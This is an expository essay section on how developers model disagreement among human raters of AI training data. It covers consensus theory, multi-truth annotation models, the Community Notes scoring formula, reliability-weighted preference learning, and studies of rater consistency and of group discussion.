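Anthropologists face a similar problem when they want to learn what a community believes but don't know in advance which informants know those beliefs well. Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory in 1986 to address this. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) compare the task to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

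The theory rests on a short derivation. Suppose each question has two possible answers and one is correct by the community's lights. Rater i knows the answer with probability D_i, called the rater's competence, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Two raters both know the answer with probability D_i D_j, and then they are certain to match. In every other case at least one of them is tossing a coin, so they match half the time. Their expected rate of matching answers is therefore

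$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_i D_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2M_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j$$

The left side of the second equation is agreement corrected for guessing, and it equals the product of the two competences. (With L possible answers and even guessing, the corrected figure is (L·M − 1)/(L − 1).)

Three raters are enough to solve for each rater's competence without an answer key. Suppose raters 1 and 2 match on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 81.5%, and 2 and 3 on 78%. Corrected for guessing, these rates become 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The square of rater 1's competence is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so rater 1 knows 90% of the answers. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

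All of this assumes there is one answer key, and the theory gives researchers a way to test that. If there is one key, a single column of competences reproduces the whole table of corrected agreements. The table then has one large eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern that column accounts for, and the other eigenvalues are close to zero. As a rule of thumb, researchers often accept that there is a single culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second.

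For the ten raters, the corrected agreement is 1 within each group. Raters from different groups agree on six of ten comparisons, so their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The resulting table has two nonzero eigenvalues, 7.2 and 2.8. Their ratio is 2.6, so the ten raters fail the test.

A researcher who ignored the failure would give raters 1 to 7 a competence of 0.99 and raters 8 to 10 a competence of 0.33. But two raters with a competence of 0.33 should match only 55% of the time, and any two of raters 8 to 10 match every time, so low competence doesn't explain this agreement. The second factor shows the division between the two groups by giving them opposite signs, with 0.13 for each of the seven and −0.94 for each of the three.

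The ratio test can miss real disagreement, though. If the two groups disagreed on one comparison in ten instead of four in ten, the ratio would be 11 and the ten raters would easily pass as a single culture, even if that one comparison was the one that mattered. A lone dissenter is also hard to detect. If nine raters were on one side and one on the other, still disagreeing on four comparisons, the ratio would be 9.5. The dissenter would look incompetent because no other rater in the data shares their view.

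In this theory, "competence" measures how closely someone's answers match the majority's, not how much they know about the world. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) calculated competence from the answers of ten language models alongside those of people from ten countries in the World Values Survey. In some domains, the models scored higher than the human respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models understood the culture better than the people who live in it.

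### More than one answer key

Later versions of the theory allow several keys. In the continuous version that Gürkan and Suchow describe, each person belongs to one of V cultures, and each culture has its own consensus answer T to every question. Person i's private view of question k is

$$Y_{ik} = T_{\Omega_i k} + \epsilon_{ik}, \qquad \text{sd}(\epsilon_{ik}) = \lambda_k / E_i$$

where Ω_i is the person's culture, E_i is the person's competence within it, and λ_k is the difficulty of the question. Two further parameters per person absorb habits such as using only the ends of the scale. Viewpoint and skill now have separate terms. Fitted to the ten raters, a model of this kind with yes-or-no answers finds two keys that differ on comparisons 7 to 10, and gives everyone a competence of 1.

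Researchers can estimate the number of cultures from the data instead of choosing it themselves. Gürkan and Suchow (2024) did this in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, using 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 survey questions about AI. Their model found four cultures, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a similar model from natural language processing. It assumes that each group of raters has its own true label for every item. Each rater has some individual probability of ignoring the item and answering by habit, and otherwise gives the group's label. Competence in this model therefore means following the standard of one's own group.

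Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. As the share of items that divided the groups grew, Dawid-Skene and four other single-truth methods, including a plain majority vote, got worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a popular single-truth model. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a single-truth model can lead a developer to mistake good raters for bad ones.

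NUTMEG needs more ratings per item when the minority group is smaller. When 30% of the raters belonged to the minority, five ratings per item were enough to recover its labels with 92% accuracy. When only 10% did, NUTMEG needed more than fifteen, because many items had one minority rater or none. On real ratings, the method improved predictions of how different demographic groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness in that dataset didn't divide along demographic lines.

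The main weakness of the design is that the developer has to supply the groups. If raters 8 to 10 differ from the rest in their view of patients' autonomy, but the developer sorts all ten by age, each age group will probably contain both views. NUTMEG will then go back to treating the minority view in each group as error.

*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) avoids this by grouping raters solely by how they label, and only afterwards checking the groups against what is known about their members. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and Perez-Cruz, 2014) also infers clusters of raters from their labels, but it assumes a single ground truth and so treats each cluster as people who share a bias. Given the ten raters, such a model could correctly identify raters 8 to 10 as a group and then correct for what it treats as their shared bias.

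### Splitting a rating into quality and viewpoint

The best-known model with a term for viewpoint is the one behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write notes to add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm decides which notes to publish. As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives it, the predicted rating of note n by user u is

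$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the user's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term is the product of the user's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, and it is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm infers these positions from the ratings. It publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40.

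Suppose 100 users rate two notes. Seventy belong to a camp with a viewpoint of +1, and thirty to a camp with a viewpoint of −1. Each note gets 70 helpful ratings, which count as 1, and the other 30 ratings count as 0. All 70 helpful ratings for the first note come from the larger camp. The second note gets 49 from the larger camp and 21 from the smaller, which is 70% of each. If μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone, the first note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.3, and the second has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5. The algorithm would publish only the second.

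*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the fitting procedure also penalises large values, and that it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. The algorithm therefore attributes whatever it can to viewpoint. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. An additional favourable rating from a user on the note's own side can even lower the note's helpfulness score.

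Agreement between camps is better evidence than a raw majority, since a faction can't produce it alone, but it doesn't prove that a note is true. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes i_n as the note's perceived helpfulness, and both camps may misjudge it. Suppose 10% of each camp are pharmacists who know that a popular note about a medicine is false, and everyone else finds it helpful. With 90% approval on both sides, the note's helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is 0, so the algorithm would publish it. Conversely, a correct note that one camp resents may never reach the 0.40 threshold.

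The formula also has no term for a rater's skill. Leniency is a tendency to approve of notes in general, regardless of whether they are the right ones. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists additional parts of the working system that offer some protection, including models for particular topics and groups and a filter on raters' own helpfulness. But each of those models still represents viewpoint by a single number, so a division between people who know some pharmacology and people who don't will show up only if it happens to follow the main political division.

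### Reliability weights in preference learning

Several recent methods estimate raters' reliability while training a language model, so that votes from reliable raters count for more. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid-Skene directly, with three answers for each comparison (A, B or a tie). They drop the comparisons that come out as ties and give the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree more.

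On MultiPref, whose comparisons come from 227 raters, the estimated reliability averaged 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some raters scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had simply judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. (One remedy, which Xu and Jurgens discuss, is partial pooling: the model assumes that all raters' parameters come from one shared distribution, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the average.)

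The share of ties rose from 12%, when the votes were merged without weights, to 29%. Models trained on the result mostly did better on two benchmarks of chatbot quality. For example, the length-corrected win rate of a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from 73% to 80%. A few scores fell by about a point.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as a single rater. The scores of 0.479 to 0.699 they report for six "annotators" therefore describe positions, and each position may combine ratings from more than one person.

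A two-answer version of this method would settle comparisons 7 to 10 in favour of A, as Dawid-Skene does. It would give raters 8 to 10 a reliability of 0.71 and the others 1. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, each disputed comparison would push the model towards A 69% as strongly as a unanimous one. The weighting makes the model slightly less confident in the majority's view, but nothing in the training favours the minority's.

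Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, go further and in effect reverse votes that they distrust. Let η be a rater's estimated reliability and p the probability that the model in training gives to the rater's choice. The method calculates the probability that the vote is correct as

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

and trains on the vote with weight w and on the opposite vote with weight 1 − w. Then it updates η to the average w of the rater's votes. Raters 8 to 10 agree with the majority on six comparisons of ten, so suppose that η is 0.6 for each of them. If the model has learned to give A a probability of 0.9 in a disputed comparison, a vote for B has a w of 0.14. Training treats it as 14% of a vote for B and 86% of a vote for A.

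On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found that most raters were highly reliable, but a sizeable tail had low estimated reliability. Their method raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model to 41.1%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. They also proved that the estimates of η converge to the true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. To check the estimates, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added artificial noise to copies of the data, and the estimates tracked the noise closely. No group of raters in this experiment had a standard of its own, so it doesn't show who is in the tail on MultiPref.

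Hosseini and colleagues give each rater a signed trust score, and a negative score reverses all of that rater's answers. This worked very well in simulated robot tasks with three reliable teachers and one who always leaned towards the worse option. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their agent succeeded about 85% of the time, while agents given standard training almost never did. At small budgets, a consistently wrong teacher was usually more useful than a random one, because the method could reverse the wrong answers.

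Whether it would reverse raters 8 to 10 depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the table, these raters agree with the majority more often than not, which would tend to keep their trust scores positive. If the developer collected mostly comparisons like numbers 7 to 10, perhaps because those looked the most informative, the same three people with the same values would get negative scores. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter is appropriate only when everyone shares an objective, and could otherwise override valid preferences.

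Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use no rater identities and instead give each comparison a weight, from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed). They also prove a limit on any such method. Even if a developer knew the true score gap d between two responses, and reversed labels were as common as correct ones, the best possible guess about whether a single label had been reversed would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. As the gap nears zero, the guess becomes no better than chance, and these close comparisons are also where people are most likely to differ.

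In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons. As they reversed more labels, the model trained the ordinary way got steadily worse, until it won only 34.5% of its contests against a model trained on the original labels. A model trained with the new weights won between 53% and 55%, however many labels they reversed. But the weights were imprecise, since only 26% to 51% of the total correction fell on the reversed labels.

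These are real improvements in robustness to random error. But in the experiments with language models, a higher win rate doesn't show whether a method removed mistakes from the data or a minority's considered preferences. Another model judged every comparison and applied one standard to all the responses. Such a judge will prefer the result if the method removes mistakes, but it may also prefer the result if removing the minority's preferences leaves a more uniform standard close to its own.

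### A shared value or a shared misconception

A model with several answer keys would be fairer to raters 8 to 10 than any of these methods if the story about them is true. But the three raters would cast exactly the same votes if response B were wrong about the medicine in comparisons 7 to 10 and they believed it because they had all read the same misleading article. The eigenvalues would still be 7.2 and 2.8, and the two-culture model would still find two keys and ten fully competent raters, even though three of them were repeating a mistake. The article might instead have misled the other seven.

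No model in this family can tell these cases apart. NUTMEG would treat the second group's answers as that group's truth, and the model of Moreno and colleagues would treat them as a bias. The researcher decides between the two by choosing a model, before looking at any data. Checking whether raters are careful doesn't help either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as either judging an item carefully or picking at random. It proposes monitoring whether raters are consistent with themselves, since people may legitimately prefer different things. Raters 8 to 10 would pass that check whether their answers came from a value or a false belief.

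The four cultures in the survey about AI have the same ambiguity. Some questions asked how responsible it is to use AI for purposes such as facial recognition, which is largely a matter of values. Others asked how likely AI is to bring economic prosperity or reduce human error, which people can get wrong. One culture was consistently more positive than the rest, and another more negative. Gürkan and Suchow could not have determined from the answers alone how much of this difference came from values and how much from predictions.

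Information about the raters gives a developer more evidence. *Voices in a Crowd*, for example, compares its clusters with information about their members. If raters 8 to 10 all turned out to be pharmacists, the developer would have good reason to suspect that they knew something about the medicine that the others didn't. The developer still couldn't be sure, because pharmacists may also have a professional view of how much patients should decide for themselves.

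## What changes when raters are asked again, or talk to each other?

The easiest way to learn more about a vote is to ask the same person again. If the answer changes although nothing else has, at least one of the two answers was probably noise. A developer can also give raters new information before asking again, such as a missing fact or another rater's reasons, and see who changes their mind. In principle, disagreement over facts should shrink as raters share evidence, while disagreement over values should persist.

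Asking raters again or having them talk to each other reveals more than one round of votes can, but the results are harder to interpret than this suggests, partly because people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### How often raters repeat themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

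Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is Key*, reviewed work on labelled language data and found that few projects report self-agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. In their experiments on four tasks, raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

Is that enough to explain why raters disagree with one another? Suppose every rater has one steady answer to a comparison and gives the other answer by accident with probability e. Let q be the share of raters whose steady answer is A. Then

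$$\text{self-agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{share of votes for A} = q(1-e) + (1-q)\,e$$

If raters contradict themselves 25% of the time, e is about 0.15. If 60% of the votes go to A, q is about 0.64. Removing the noise therefore turns a 60–40 split into a 64–36 split, so nearly all of the disagreement is stable. For noise alone to produce a 60–40 split, raters who all steadily prefer A would have to choose B 40% of the time, and they would agree with themselves only 52% of the time.

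*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to testing models. It estimates each rater's steady answer and scores a model against those individual answers instead of a merged label. On a toxic comment detection task, this lowered measured performance from 0.95 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Even with the noise removed, many raters' steady answers still differed from one another, so no single label could match them all.

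### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) looked for unstable answers in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score the responses models give them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts for how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

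These figures overstate how often raters contradicted themselves, because many of the pairs were not the same item shown twice. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and no rater saw an identical prompt again. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt worse than the other. In one of these, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations come from raters who scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which is what Ghafouri and colleagues expect of a consistent rater.

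A stricter and more useful count in the same paper includes only raters who scored two equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, or scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. That leaves 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%.

One rater scored two prompts 100 and 0, though both asked, in slightly different words, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems by tampering with its boron. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, a judgement formed on the spot from whatever catches the rater's attention. But it could also be a competence gap. A rater who doesn't know that boron absorbs neutrons, and so slows a reactor down, can't easily tell that the two requests are the same and has to go by how alarming the words sound. Large scoring gaps between equivalent prompts were most common for the two technical pairs, on reactors (24% of raters)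 and on reverse-engineering software (22%), compared with 5% for a pair about where Goldman Sachs executives studied.

PRISM does contain some exact repeats. In 44 of its 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand:

- 25 were non-attitudes, like the scores for the greeting;
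- 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model;
- 4 looked like misreadings, such as a score of 47 for a model that had merely repeated the user's question;
- 1 looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The sorting shows what kinds of instability occur but not how common they are, because it left out repeats that raters scored consistently. It also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about a given response. Some of the swings may have more ordinary explanations. For example, PRISM displays several models' responses to an opening prompt side by side, so a rater may score the same greeting lower when a friendlier one appears next to it.

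### What happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result uses a measure of inconsistency based on 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, rather than on repeated or reworded questions. For each rater and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

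They then simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels from the full pool, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure is roughly the sum of the two counts. Dropping only the less consistent half would flip about 11% of verdicts.

The consistent half also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but the ratio may partly measure a difference in values. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm 5, 5, 50, 95 and 95, because two ask how to keep someone safe and two ask for instructions. Another rater scores all five 90 because of the topic. The first rater has a high ratio and the second has a ratio of zero, but the second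 isn't more reliable. If permissive people tend to look at what each prompt asks for, and strict people tend to reject whole topics, a developer who filtered by the ratio to improve data quality would be removing one side of a value disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They found that age, politics, education and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

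No consistency check can catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because that rater will give the same answers every time. A stable false belief also passes these checks, as it did for the misled majority among the four populations described earlier.

### Asking raters whether their reasons still hold

In a better retest, raters give reasons as well as answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* on natural language inference, where raters read a premise and decide whether it makes a second statement true, false or undetermined. They chose 500 items from a dataset built to include items on which people disagree.

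Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four raters, all with training in computational linguistics, give every item one or more labels and write a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. The explanations had no names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error if no rater who gave it still stood by their explanation.

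In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two raters called the statement undetermined because the premise gives no maximum. One called it true and later rejected their own explanation. Another called it false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and later rejected their own explanation too, although two of the other raters accepted it.

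Raters withdrew 11% of their explanations, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors by the definition above. Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement among the raters from 0.35 to 0.50, on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three raters accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. This second increase is less informative, because selecting labels that most raters approve of almost guarantees higher agreement. Even then, items kept an average of 1.28 labels each, so some of the original disagreement survived review.

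Reasons were also better evidence of error than votes were. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways to predict which labels their writers would withdraw. Ranking labels by the other three raters' approvals put 47 real errors among the 100 most suspicious labels, while ranking them by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen each label put 35 there. GPT-4, reading the explanations, found 46, though it did worse over the whole ranking. The three raters did better than the 100 crowdworkers, but they had the same training as the writers and had reviewed the same explanations.

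Raters saw everyone's explanations before deciding about their own, which weakens the design. A rater who withdrew a label may have noticed a slip, learned something from a colleague or given way to the others. A third round, in which raters reviewed only their own explanations, would have helped separate these reasons.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models write and review the explanations instead, which is far cheaper. The models produced explanations for nearly every possible label, about three per item compared with 1.76 for people, and then rejected many of them on review. Removing the labels that the models rejected improved a model trained on the data more than removing the labels that people had withdrawn did. This may be a good way to clean a dataset, but a model's rejection of a label doesn't show whether a particular rater would stand by it.

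### One truth or several?

The VariErr data are rich enough for a more formal analysis. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here μ is the shared truth about the item, and δ is the rater's own stable departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty β (not the consistency parameter from earlier sections), the rater's general tendencies ρ, such as expertise or strictness, and momentary noise σ. Raters are all trying to report the same truth if δ is always zero, but are reporting different truths if δ is large.

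Chew and colleagues first treated the label with the most approved explanations as correct. Errors then varied much more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between raters (0.09). When they instead counted an answer as an error only if the rater later withdrew the explanation for it, the variance between raters was 1.41 and the variance between items was close to zero, so how often explanations were withdrawn depended almost entirely on the rater. This could mean that some raters made more mistakes, or that some were readier to admit them.

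They also report a variance of 0.05 between "trials" as evidence of momentary noise, but the two trials are two ways of scoring a single answer. Nobody labelled the same item twice, so these data can't show how much a rater's labels would vary from day to day.

To decide between one truth and several, Chew and colleagues looked at who approved whose explanations. The probability that reviewer k approves writer i's explanation for item j is

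$$\text{logit}\,P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u^{\text{writer}}_i + u^{\text{reviewer}}_k + u^{\text{item}}_j + u^{\text{pair}}_{ik}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The last term allows some pairs of people to approve of each other's reasoning more than their general habits would predict. If there is one truth, most of the variance should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If there are several, the variance from writers and pairs should be much larger than the variance from items.

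On a typical item, a typical reviewer approved about 90% of explanations. The table gives each term's estimated variance and how far the approval rate moves when that term alone is a standard deviation below or above average.

| Source of variation | Variance | Approval rate, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Pair of writer and reviewer | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |
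| Writer | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several truths better than one. The support from their own formal criterion is mixed, since the writer and pair variances add up to only about a quarter of the item variance. They also count the differences between reviewers, which are the largest in the table, as evidence for several truths. But a strict reviewer may read an item the same way a lenient one does and have less patience for sloppy explanations. In four of the sixteen pairs, people review their own work, so some of the pair variance may come from people being easier on themselves. With only four raters, all of these estimates are rough.

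Even a large pair variance wouldn't show a difference in values. Chew and colleagues point out that specialists might approve of other specialists' reasoning, and novices of other novices' reasoning. The data would then look the same as if there were two legitimate readings. Like the models with several answer keys, the diagnostic can't separate a stable false belief from a value, because both go into δ.

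### Letting raters argue

Another person might expose a stable misconception that retests can't. For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 crowdworkers to find out which disputes people can settle by talking.

They used two tasks. In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, and no formal definition existed to guide them. In the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. This task came with written definitions, and 25 of its 40 sentences had known answers. The experiment ran in four stages, an hour apart:

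- **Stage A.** Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence, and predicted whether others would disagree and why. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two.
- **Stage B.** The groups discussed each disputed text in a written chat under pseudonyms. Everyone had to explain their label at least once.
- **Stage C.** After another round of discussion, each worker privately chose a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable". Workers also reported what they now thought had caused the dispute.
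- **Stage D.** Workers saw one another's final answers and explained why the group had or had not agreed.

Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 usable discussions. About a third of these were between two people who disagreed. Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone ended up agreeing on one of the two labels.

Workers disagreed more in the sarcasm task than in the relation task from the start, and they gave different reasons for disagreement in each. Before the discussion, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disputes in the relation task, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. For contradictory evidence, such as a review with both sincere and mocking passages, the figures were 18% and 43%. After the discussion, 28% of workers in the relation task and 43% in the sarcasm task blamed a fuzzy definition.

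These reasons predicted which disputes would end in agreement. In a statistical model of the outcomes, groups in which everyone called the case a matter of taste had about one-ninth the odds of settling it as otherwise similar groups in which nobody did. Blaming a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence cut the odds to a little under a quarter. This seems to support the idea that value disagreement persists after people share their evidence.

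This evidence is weaker than it seems, because workers gave these reasons after the discussion. A group that has argued for half an hour without agreeing may well decide that the question is subjective. The type of task is a fairer test, because the researchers fixed it in advance. With the stated reasons held constant, sarcasm disputes were no less likely to end in agreement than relation disputes, and if anything slightly more likely. So reaching agreement through discussion isn't good evidence that the question had a right answer.

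Discussion made people more accurate on the relation task. Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their labels without discussion. One group of 26 saw how others had voted, and the other group of 24 saw nothing new. Neither improved detectably on the original answers, while workers who had discussed the sentences did. The gain therefore seems to have come from hearing reasons, not from taking a second look or learning which answer was popular.

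### Arguments that can beat a majority

Two other systems suggest how much sharing reasons can improve accuracy when a question has a right answer. One of them, *MicroTalk* (Drapeau and colleagues, 2016), has some workers justify their labels in writing and shows those justifications to workers who chose the opposite label. The workers never meet, and an algorithm picks which justifications to show, partly by how readable they are. Drapeau and colleagues designed MicroTalk for questions that most workers get wrong, where majority voting and estimates of rater reliability both fail. It produced more accurate labels than voting did for the same budget.

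*Cicero* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed justifications with live conversation between two workers, so each could respond to the other's actual mistake. On a relation task like the one above, this raised individual workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the MicroTalk approach. On a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

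That is a much larger gain than reweighting votes could be expected to deliver on such questions. If a pharmacist can tell nine other raters why stopping the medicine is dangerous, the developer doesn't need to know in advance who the pharmacist is. But both systems measured success by accuracy, so their results don't show what happens to a disagreement over values. A workflow that pays people to agree on the right label could also push them to agree on questions that have no right label.

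### Matching the remedy to the kind of uncertainty

A developer could try to identify which disputes need discussion. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked raters to mark a range of acceptable scores for each item instead of a single one. Wide ranges suggest that individual raters are unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity, while narrow ranges in different places suggest that raters are sure but disagree.

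Their ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. Their disagreement score starts from the share of each rater's range that overlaps with another's, subtracts the overlap they would expect by chance (which is the width of the other range, on a scale from 0 to 1), and reverses the sign. For two raters:

| Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
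| Both mark 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| One marks 0.1 to 0.3, the other 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The score doesn't account for distance. Moving the last range from 0.7–0.9 down to 0.4–0.6 would leave the score at 0.2, even though the raters would be much closer together.

Chen and Zhang had raters score 50 word pairs for relatedness and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. To clarify ambiguous items, they added context, either a sentence using each word or the comment being replied to. For disputed items, a separate group discussed the dispute and wrote a guideline, which the researchers added to the instructions for later raters.

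Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. But a tenth of 50 items is only five, and the five most extreme scores in a noisy set will usually be less extreme when measured again, even without added context or guidelines.

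When every item came with context, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Chen and Zhang treat this as a reason not to apply one remedy everywhere. The rise would also make sense if some raters had agreed only because they were all unsure. Once raters know what a comment was replying to, those with different ideas of what is toxic can rate it differently, so sharing information can expose disagreements about values as well as resolve disagreements about facts.

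Guidelines, such as the rule about always referring patients to their doctor, can hide a disagreement without settling it. Disagreement may therefore fall only because raters are following instructions.

### Why people change their minds

A rater who changes sides after a discussion may have learned something, and one who holds out may have different values, but there are at least four ways these inferences can be wrong.

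In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s, volunteers judged the length of lines alongside actors who all gave the same wrong answer, and went along with the actors about a third of the time. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to prevent conformity by using pseudonyms, private final answers and an "irresolvable" option. But they also offered workers a bonus for each case in which the whole group voted for the correct answer, so nobody could earn it while the group was divided.

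Schaekermann and colleagues checked for conformity in 136 discussions that began with two workers against one. About half ended in agreement with the original majority, which they took as a sign that their design discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes both discussions that the lone dissenter won and discussions that ended without agreement. If 50 of 100 dissenters gave in, 45 held out and 5 won the others over, the result would look the same, even though the majority would have won ten times as often as the minority. Better evidence on this point comes from the group that saw votes without reasons, which didn't become more accurate. Workers in that group may still have copied each other, but if so, it didn't improve their accuracy.

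People can also persuade each other of things that are false. In the relation task, Schaekermann and colleagues looked at disputes that ended in agreement and had a known answer. Agreement was less likely to be correct when workers said afterwards that the case needed more expertise. It seems that these groups could tell that they were out of their depth and settled on an answer anyway. In the medicine example, a rater might say, "My doctor told me I could just stop, and I was fine." This is vivid and sincere, and if no one in the group knows better, it may win. The developer would see a dispute over facts shrinking as raters shared their evidence, just as the logic predicts, while the label got worse. (Persuasive error is also a central worry about debates between AI systems, which a later section takes up.)

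Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups in which some members wrote much more than others were more likely to agree, and more likely to be right when they did. Perhaps the person who knew the answer explained it and the others had little to add. The result is surprising, since one might expect a group dominated by one person to be less accurate, and it rests on few cases with known answers. It needs repeating before anyone designs a workflow around it.

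Discussion can also change raters' values. Suppose a rater prefers the response that sends the patient to a doctor. Another rater describes how it feels to receive that answer for the fifth time, and the first rater decides that the patient's independence matters more than they had thought. The disagreement was about values, and it disappeared without either rater learning a new fact about medicines or correcting a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some real but unsettled views may become firmer with deliberation, and that people often form their judgements while answering. If so, a developer has to decide, partly on the basis of values, whether to train a model on what people think at first or on what they think after discussion.

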